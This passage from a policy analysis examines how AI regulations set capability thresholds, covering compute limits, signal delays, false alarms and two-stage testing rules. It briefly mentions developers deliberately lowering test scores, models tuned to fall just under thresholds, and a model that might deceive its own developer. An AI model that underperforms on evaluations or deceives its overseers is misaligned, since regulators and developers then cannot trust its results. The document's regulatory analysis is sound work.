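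The Code is also the only official text here that gives forecasts a formal role. Each signatory must sort its risks into tiers and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. As the forecasters' record shows, the estimated dates could easily be too late. The estimates give the AI Office advance notice, but no duty starts when a forecast reaches a particular date.

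The Commission has set no public timetable for revising the thresholds. When the Code came out, a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommended reviewing it regularly but at longer intervals than for the models, for example every two years, so that companies would know what to expect.

### California and New York

The United States first used a compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. In July 2025, Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* reported that a revised California bill, SB 53, covered any developer that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

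The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September added a revenue test. Every developer above the compute line has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. Because the revenue test doesn't measure capability, a start-up with a highly capable model but few customers would avoid these additional duties until the year after its revenue passed the limit.

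From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them, by passing a new law. The department could therefore identify an outdated threshold long before the legislature changes it. In the EU, by contrast, one body can act quickly but has no fixed date for deciding.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, known as distillation, if that training cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office will publish annual reports on the largest developers.

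### A federal test that nobody outside can see

The federal government's approach depends much more on officials' judgement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that the result was a licensing system in practice.

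The government has not published the test it uses to select models, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, a developer can't tell in advance whether a model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. Secrecy does prevent a company from tuning a model to score just below a known threshold, and it lets officials act on evidence that no benchmark covers. The government could keep both benefits if it published the kinds of evidence it considers and kept only the test questions secret.

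The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by named companies and doesn't rely on a capability score. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Naming companies avoids the problems of measuring capability, but a new developer with an equally capable model isn't covered until it signs.

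### Company frameworks

Companies' own policies come closest to using capability itself as the trigger. At least 12 companies had a framework for managing severe AI risks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Nine of the policies METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had capability thresholds, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These thresholds usually describe an ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company judges from many tests whether a model has it. METR found that xAI and the start-up Magic relied much more on numerical benchmarks. In its 2024 policy, for example, Magic promised a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark.

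The three leading developers at first promised to repeat their tests after a fixed increase in effective compute, but each has since loosened or replaced that promise. The last column shows how often the original compute trigger would apply if a company's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate assumed only for comparison.

| Company | Original trigger | Later rule | Original compute interval |
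|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, and every three months (2023) | Fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements (2024), then risk reports every three to six months (2026) | 7.2 months |
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase (2023) | Before major deployments, with no fixed multiple (2025) | 3.6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests, and a new assessment after a material rise in performance (2025) | 9.3 months |

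The later versions have some advantages. Effective compute is difficult to calculate when a model improves through better tools or longer reasoning, and a fixed multiple can require a full round of tests on a model that has hardly changed. A jump in performance is a more direct reason to test. But the company itself decides what counts as "major" or "material", whereas an outside auditor could have checked whether it had tested after every doubling of effective compute.

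Companies can also revise these policies whenever they like. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025) and version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025). Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 nine months after its release. Developers that signed the EU's Code must now explain changes to the AI Office and give it a copy within five business days.

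#### Promises that depend on rivals

Some commitments depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train models without adequate protections in place. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

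The companies argue that a developer that stops alone adds little safety if a less careful rival carries on. Critics can answer that when every company makes its safeguards depend on the others', a single release could weaken them all. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits this, but the standard can still fall a long way if each company only has to be slightly better than the worst.

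Conditions of this kind also depend on knowing reliably who is ahead. The leading rankings disagreed about that in October 2026, and none of them includes unreleased models. A company that wanted to avoid a delay could find a respectable signal showing that it was not in the lead.

### Why regulators settled on training compute

An arena rating would be awkward in any of these rules. It depends on visitors' votes, so a developer can't calculate it alone during training. Its zero point is also arbitrary, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates only the differences between models' ratings, so a legal limit of 1,500 points could change meaning whenever Arena adjusted its scale. Article 51 mentions "indicators" as well as benchmarks, which might allow the Commission to consider a rating as supporting evidence, but no one has made a rating a threshold. Market prices have a further problem because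 basing a rule on a price changes that price, as is familiar from finance.

Training compute avoids most of this. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers that the developer chooses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. If the company uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold because the EU counts those operations too. The company knows these figures before training starts. Apart from forecasts, every other signal discussed so far requires an existing model to test, sell or talk about.

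Compute is also hard to understate. A company can make a model fail a test, but it can't reduce the number of operations in a training run without making the run smaller. Electricity use and chip records offer ways to check the company's reported compute. The AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, describe compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and state that a model's full abilities may become clearer after release. The threshold was meant as a starting point, with benchmarks to be added later.

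The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1 was built on V3 and would have exceeded the threshold only if its extra training had used about twice as much compute as V3's. It almost certainly used far less, since DeepSeek put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. R1, the model behind the fall in Nvidia's shares, would not have triggered the presumption, although the Commission could have designated it individually.

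Distillation widens this gap. The EU counts the operations a stronger model uses to write training data, but these are usually a tiny fraction of what it took to train the stronger model. New York's original clause on distilled models was an attempt to deal with this. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that better data can also make a model more capable without adding to the operation count. Training compute also doesn't reflect a better harness or more time to reason after release.

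The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now too low to single out the most advanced models, because many developers far behind the leaders can now train models with that much compute. It is also becoming too high to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves each year. After three years, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could do what originally took 7.2 × 10²⁵ and still fall below the threshold. France and Germany's case for a higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to identify the most advanced models, but raising it would make dangerous abilities harder to catch unless the Commission also adopted a direct test of capability.

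## How should a threshold allow for the delay in its signal?

The best AI models keep improving while a slow signal catches up, so a threshold has to sit below the level that actually worries the regulator. If a measure doubles every T months and the latest reading is L months old, then:

current value = reading × 2^(L / T)

trigger = level of concern / 2^(L / T)

METR's time horizons, for example, were doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. A regulator might be concerned about models that can do tasks that take a person 40 hours, or about a working week.

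| Age of the reading | Growth since the reading | Trigger for a 40-hour concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 4 hours |

The delay L has to cover all the time from when the capability appears to when the duty applies. In the invented release timeline described earlier, that took 184 days, so the right factor is 3.2. Counting only the 23 days of testing and publication would give a factor of 1.2.

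The correction estimates the capability of the best current models, not the tested model. A model with a 13-hour horizon doesn't reach 40 hours as its results age, although a better harness may raise its horizon somewhat. But by then its developer, or a rival, probably has a better model. A duty triggered this way should therefore fall on developers and cover whatever models they are currently running, not just the tested one.

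On a scale like Epoch AI's capability index, where progress adds points instead of multiplying them, the correction is to subtract the points gained during the delay. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the trigger should be seven points lower for a six-month delay.

### How well does anyone know the doubling time?

The doubling time has kept changing. Redwood Research put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A rule's margin would have depended heavily on which figure its drafters used:

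| Doubling time | Factor for 3 months | Factor for 6 months | Factor for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 months (historical) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 6.1 months (2024) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 4.4 months (2025) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

The choice makes only a modest difference with a three-month delay, but the margin triples with a year's delay. A regulator would gain more from getting readings sooner than from estimating T better.

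Progress may have sped up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figures are capability-index scores for Anthropic's models, so they convert only roughly to time horizons. But if horizons doubled every five months in the earlier period, T could now be between 1.7 and 3.8 months, and the six-month factor between 3 and 12.

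Uncertainty about T also raises the average margin. If T is equally likely to be 2.6 or 4.6 months, the growth factor over six months is either 5.0 or 2.5, which averages 3.7. Using the average T of 3.6 months would give only 3.2. A cautious regulator would plan for 5.0.

Models also improve in jumps. Cotra notes that the best measured horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Steady growth at the 2025 rate would have brought it to 7.4 hours. Measurement error could explain the difference, but a threshold's margin should probably cover one ordinary jump as well as the trend.

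A doubling time from one field may be wrong for another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train on the results. It would be risky to assume that T is also 3.6 months for, say, advice on laboratory work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects to such extrapolations altogether. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the correction, because a regulator could set the level of concern on the same scale as the readings. But Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. A T of 3.6 months is therefore probably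 too short if the worry is about messy research projects. It may be about right for cyberattacks, which are closer to METR's tasks because it is easy to check whether they worked.

### Where the correction breaks down

The formula assumes that the reading can keep rising, which isn't true of a saturated test. Suppose errors in the answer key keep any model without access to the key from scoring above 95%. Multiplying a six-month-old score of 95% by 3.2 gives 304%, which is meaningless. Dividing a 95% trigger by 3.2 gives about 30%, a score that much weaker models would pass. Converting scores to the S-shaped curve before applying the formula helps in the middle of the range but not at the top.

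A time horizon has a similar problem when METR has too few hard tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, time horizons would take about 13 months to rise from the lower figure to the upper one, so there is little point in correcting the estimate for a two-week delay.

The formula also doesn't work for a ranking, because first place has no doubling time. Arena's points do measure distances between models, but only in win rates against other models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a small step in a score might be a large or a trivial improvement. Fithian found that some tenfold increases in horizon are much easier than others, which supports this. The correction can still predict what METR would measure today, but whether a 40-hour horizon is dangerous is a separate judgement.

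### The months before release

Most public signals also miss the time when only a developer's own staff can use a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must give the US regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether developers assess their internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release.

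The length of this period varies a great deal. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, writes that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept the work behind o1 secret for ten. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad while it was still unavailable to the public. There were several more cases in 2026:

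- Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos one month after its staff began using it, according to Buck, although it had not released the model.
- Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all appear to have been in internal use before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).
- In August, Anthropic's risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was better than Claude Mythos 5, as Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported.
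- On 5 September, two days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the head of OpenAI's coding product said that having the model early had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes the post.
- In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

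Buck estimates that working inside a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate covers all information useful for safety, not just capability, and compares insiders with a well-connected researcher who hears the rumours. A regulator who only reads leaderboards could be further behind. Adding METR's median wait of 15 days brings the total delay to three months, which gives a factor of 1.8. If the internal period were as long as GPT-4's, the factor would be 4.2.

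Buck, writing before Anthropic released Mythos, thought competition was making companies release models quickly. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that by November OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The gap between unreleased and public models may well have widened between Buck's writing and November.

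The gap between internal and released models could widen further. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a release takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and general usefulness, which distracts a company from building its next model. Buck agrees that a company with a secure lead would have less reason to publish. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 10 of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release.

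California's SB 53 partly addresses this delay. Buck notes that it requires companies to report to the state's emergency office every three months on risks from models in internal use. At the latest growth rate, though, models' time horizons grow 1.8-fold between reports.

### How often would a noisy signal raise a false alarm?

A regulator could cut the delay by using a faster signal, but fast signals are often noisy. Arena's AutoEval ratings take less than an hour, for example, so a regulator could in principle have a fresh one every morning. Suppose a duty applies to any model rated 1,500 or more, each morning's rating uses a new sample of requests, and its error has a standard deviation of five points. A model with a true rating of 1,490 has a 2.3% chance of crossing the line on any given day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

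1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 ≈ 50%

Three simple changes would reduce this. The last column gives the usual delay if the developer replaces the model with one whose true rating is 1,510.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of 1,500 or more | 50% | None |
| One reading of 1,505 or more | 4% | Usually none |
| Two such readings of 1,500 in a row | 1.5% | One day |
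| Four-day average of 1,500 or more | Under 0.1% | One to three days |

The delays are short because capability jumps suddenly in the example. When capability rises gradually, raising the threshold can add a much longer delay. If scores on Epoch's index rise by 14 points a year, a threshold three points higher would be crossed about 11 weeks later. Averaging adds less delay. A 30-day average is about half a month behind a steady trend, and a time horizon grows by only 10% in that time.

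Setting separate levels for starting and ending a duty stops it from switching on and off repeatedly. Under the one-reading rule, a model whose true rating is exactly 1,500 would change status about 15 times in 30 days. If the duty starts at 1,500 but ends only below 1,485, that model's chance of losing it on a given day is about one in 740. But a duty triggered by a false alarm also lasts longer. The model at 1,490 would keep it for about six days instead of losing it almost at once.

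All of these figures assume that each day's error is independent of the last, which is rarely true of real signals. Arena's ordinary ratings reuse old votes, and a stale offer can distort a thinly traded price for weeks. If daily errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 30 readings reduces the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones, according to the formula for forecasters' shared mistakes. A second reading should therefore come from a different source.

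A rule based on first place would be especially unstable. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led xAI by eight points on Arena in March, 1,503 to 1,495. With the same five-point error in each rating, xAI would appear ahead about one day in eight.

### Wide margins and earlier measurements

The simplest design is to set the trigger well below the level of concern. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, included a buffer so that its tests would give warning before a model became dangerous. But a wide margin also covers many models that pose no problem. If the level of concern is 40 hours and the margin is a factor of 3.2, a developer whose best public model manages 13 hours already has duties. A wide margin is easier to defend if the early duty is light, such as allowing an outside test, and heavier duties wait for the result.

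A regulator could instead shorten the delay by using a measure that is available earlier. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of training and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text, and a loss of 0.76 to guessing among 2.1. Under the proposal, no developer would pass an agreed first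 limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected on 4 December that each company measures its loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on this stage alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, which might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A shared private test set could make losses comparable, but it wouldn't stop the shift to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute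 more efficiently. Perplexity seems most useful as an early warning that a model needs testing.

### Fixed intervals and waiting periods

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with tests at fixed intervals of compute or time. If a developer tests every three months and each test takes 15 days, the latest result can be three and a half months old, which is long enough for time horizons to double. Tests scheduled by compute automatically become more frequent when training speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly as fast as time horizons, testing after every fourfold increase lets the horizon grow about fourfold between tests. But a compute interval can miss improvements from better tools, so it makes sense to set both a time limit and a compute limit and test when the first is reached.

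A waiting period instead holds back the next model while the signal catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, includes "speed limits" among five principles for legislation. He wants to bar developers, initially for 60 to 90 days, from using a new model to help build a better one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

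METR's log can help set the length of the wait. Of the eight models METR added between September 2025 and February 2026, three had a published time horizon within 14 days of release, and two more had one on day 15. Seven had one within 60 days, and all eight within 90. A 14-day wait would therefore often end before outsiders had a result, while 90 days would have been enough for all eight models.

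Those figures start from a model's release, but Amodei's waiting period could run while the model is still internal. Patel therefore proposes that a model must have been in public use for at least 90 days before its developer can use it to build a successor. Some models may be too dangerous to release, but Patel argues that a model a company can't trust with the public is even less safe to use for building the next one. That is persuasive for a model that might deceive its own developer, but less so for a well-behaved model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon, because a company can supervise a few thousand employees far more closely than the public. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, would provide test results without a release.

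### Thresholds that move or expire

A relative threshold like the EU's has an advantage when signals are slow, because a delay that affects every model equally doesn't change their order. But delays differ from model to model, and METR's have ranged from zero to 77 days.

A relative threshold can also exempt dangerous open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed models, so a rule covering models within six points of the leader would usually miss them. Adding a fixed minimum would solve this, because any model above it would stay covered however far ahead the leaders moved.

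Fixed thresholds need regular review. A two-year interval, as suggested for the EU's Code of Practice, would help companies plan, but time horizons would grow about 100-fold between reviews at the latest rate. Hobbhahn and colleagues' six-month updates would keep up much better.

An expiry date would force a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. If the duty lapses, companies gain from delaying the review, and if the old threshold stays, the expiry date adds little. A better default might be a formula that adjusts the margin each quarter from the latest doubling time until the regulator replaces it. Companies could calculate the margin in advance, which would answer most of the objection about planning. The formula would need a cap because one bad estimate of the doubling time could move the threshold a long way.

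### A fast signal followed by a direct test

In a two-stage rule, a fast signal triggers a direct evaluation, and only the result of that evaluation can trigger duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal similarly uses a cheap benchmark to select which models take the rest of the tests. Amodei's auditors and embedded evaluators could carry out the second stage.

Using the first signal only to trigger a direct evaluation makes false alarms much less harmful. Suppose 100 new models appear in a year and five are above the level of concern. A loose first signal flags all five but also 30% of the other 95, or about 28. If that signal imposed duties by itself, most of them would fall on developers whose models were below the level of concern. If the direct evaluation is right 95% of the time, it will wrongly confirm only one or two of the 28 and will probably catch all five dangerous models. This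 requires 33 evaluations a year.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that the 3,200 hours of human timing mentioned earlier would cost more than a million dollars. That is a lot for a non-profit but very little for a government or companies that spend billions on training.

Access to the evidence is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside information, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could plausibly be read in several ways. A law could give a regulator the full version, so that a second team could check the conclusion without making trade secrets public.

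The fast signal can also miss a dangerous model. Developers can lower a score on purpose, and no leaderboard includes a model that nobody outside the developer has tried. The first stage should therefore have several possible triggers, including events that only the developer can report, such as the start of internal use. A market price could be another trigger, although traders would price in an expected evaluation, as they do an expected bank rescue.

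### Two designs applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Suppose the level of concern is 168 on Epoch's index. A rule with a six-month margin would set the trigger at 161 and apply to any developer with a model above it. OpenAI had already passed the trigger with GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, which Lee lists at 162. The table compares this rule with a two-stage rule and a plain threshold of 168. It assumes that every score or evaluation takes 15 days unless the actual date is known.

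| Rule | What triggers it | Duties begin | Relative to Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score of 168, no margin | Epoch's score of 169 for Astra | By 23 October | Up to 50 days after |
| Index score of 161, six-month margin | GPT-5.6 Sol's score | 24 July | 41 days before |
| Two stages, public signal | Astra joins Arena's coding list on 5 September | 20 September | 17 days after |
| Two stages, developer's own finding | OpenAI announces the "Critical" cyber rating on 1 September | 16 September | 13 days after |
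| Two stages, internal use | OpenAI's staff begin using Astra, assumed to be on 19 June | 4 July | 61 days before |

The plain threshold is so late partly because Epoch's first score for Astra, 166, was below it. In the two-stage rule, waiting for a second public signal would have taken only three more days, since Arena added Astra to its agent list on 8 September.

The wide margin works here because it covers OpenAI on the basis of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires no secret information, but it also covers every other developer with a model above 161, including any that would never have reached 168. It would have failed if OpenAI had skipped GPT-5.6 Sol, or if a new company's first release had been a model like Astra.

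The two-stage rule relies on an assessment of Astra itself, so it avoids both problems. But with a public trigger, it takes effect only after release, when OpenAI's staff had already been using the model for an unknown period. The last row assumes that internal use began 2.5 months before release, a date invented for this example because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real one. A rule could use the start of internal use as its trigger only if developers had to report that date.
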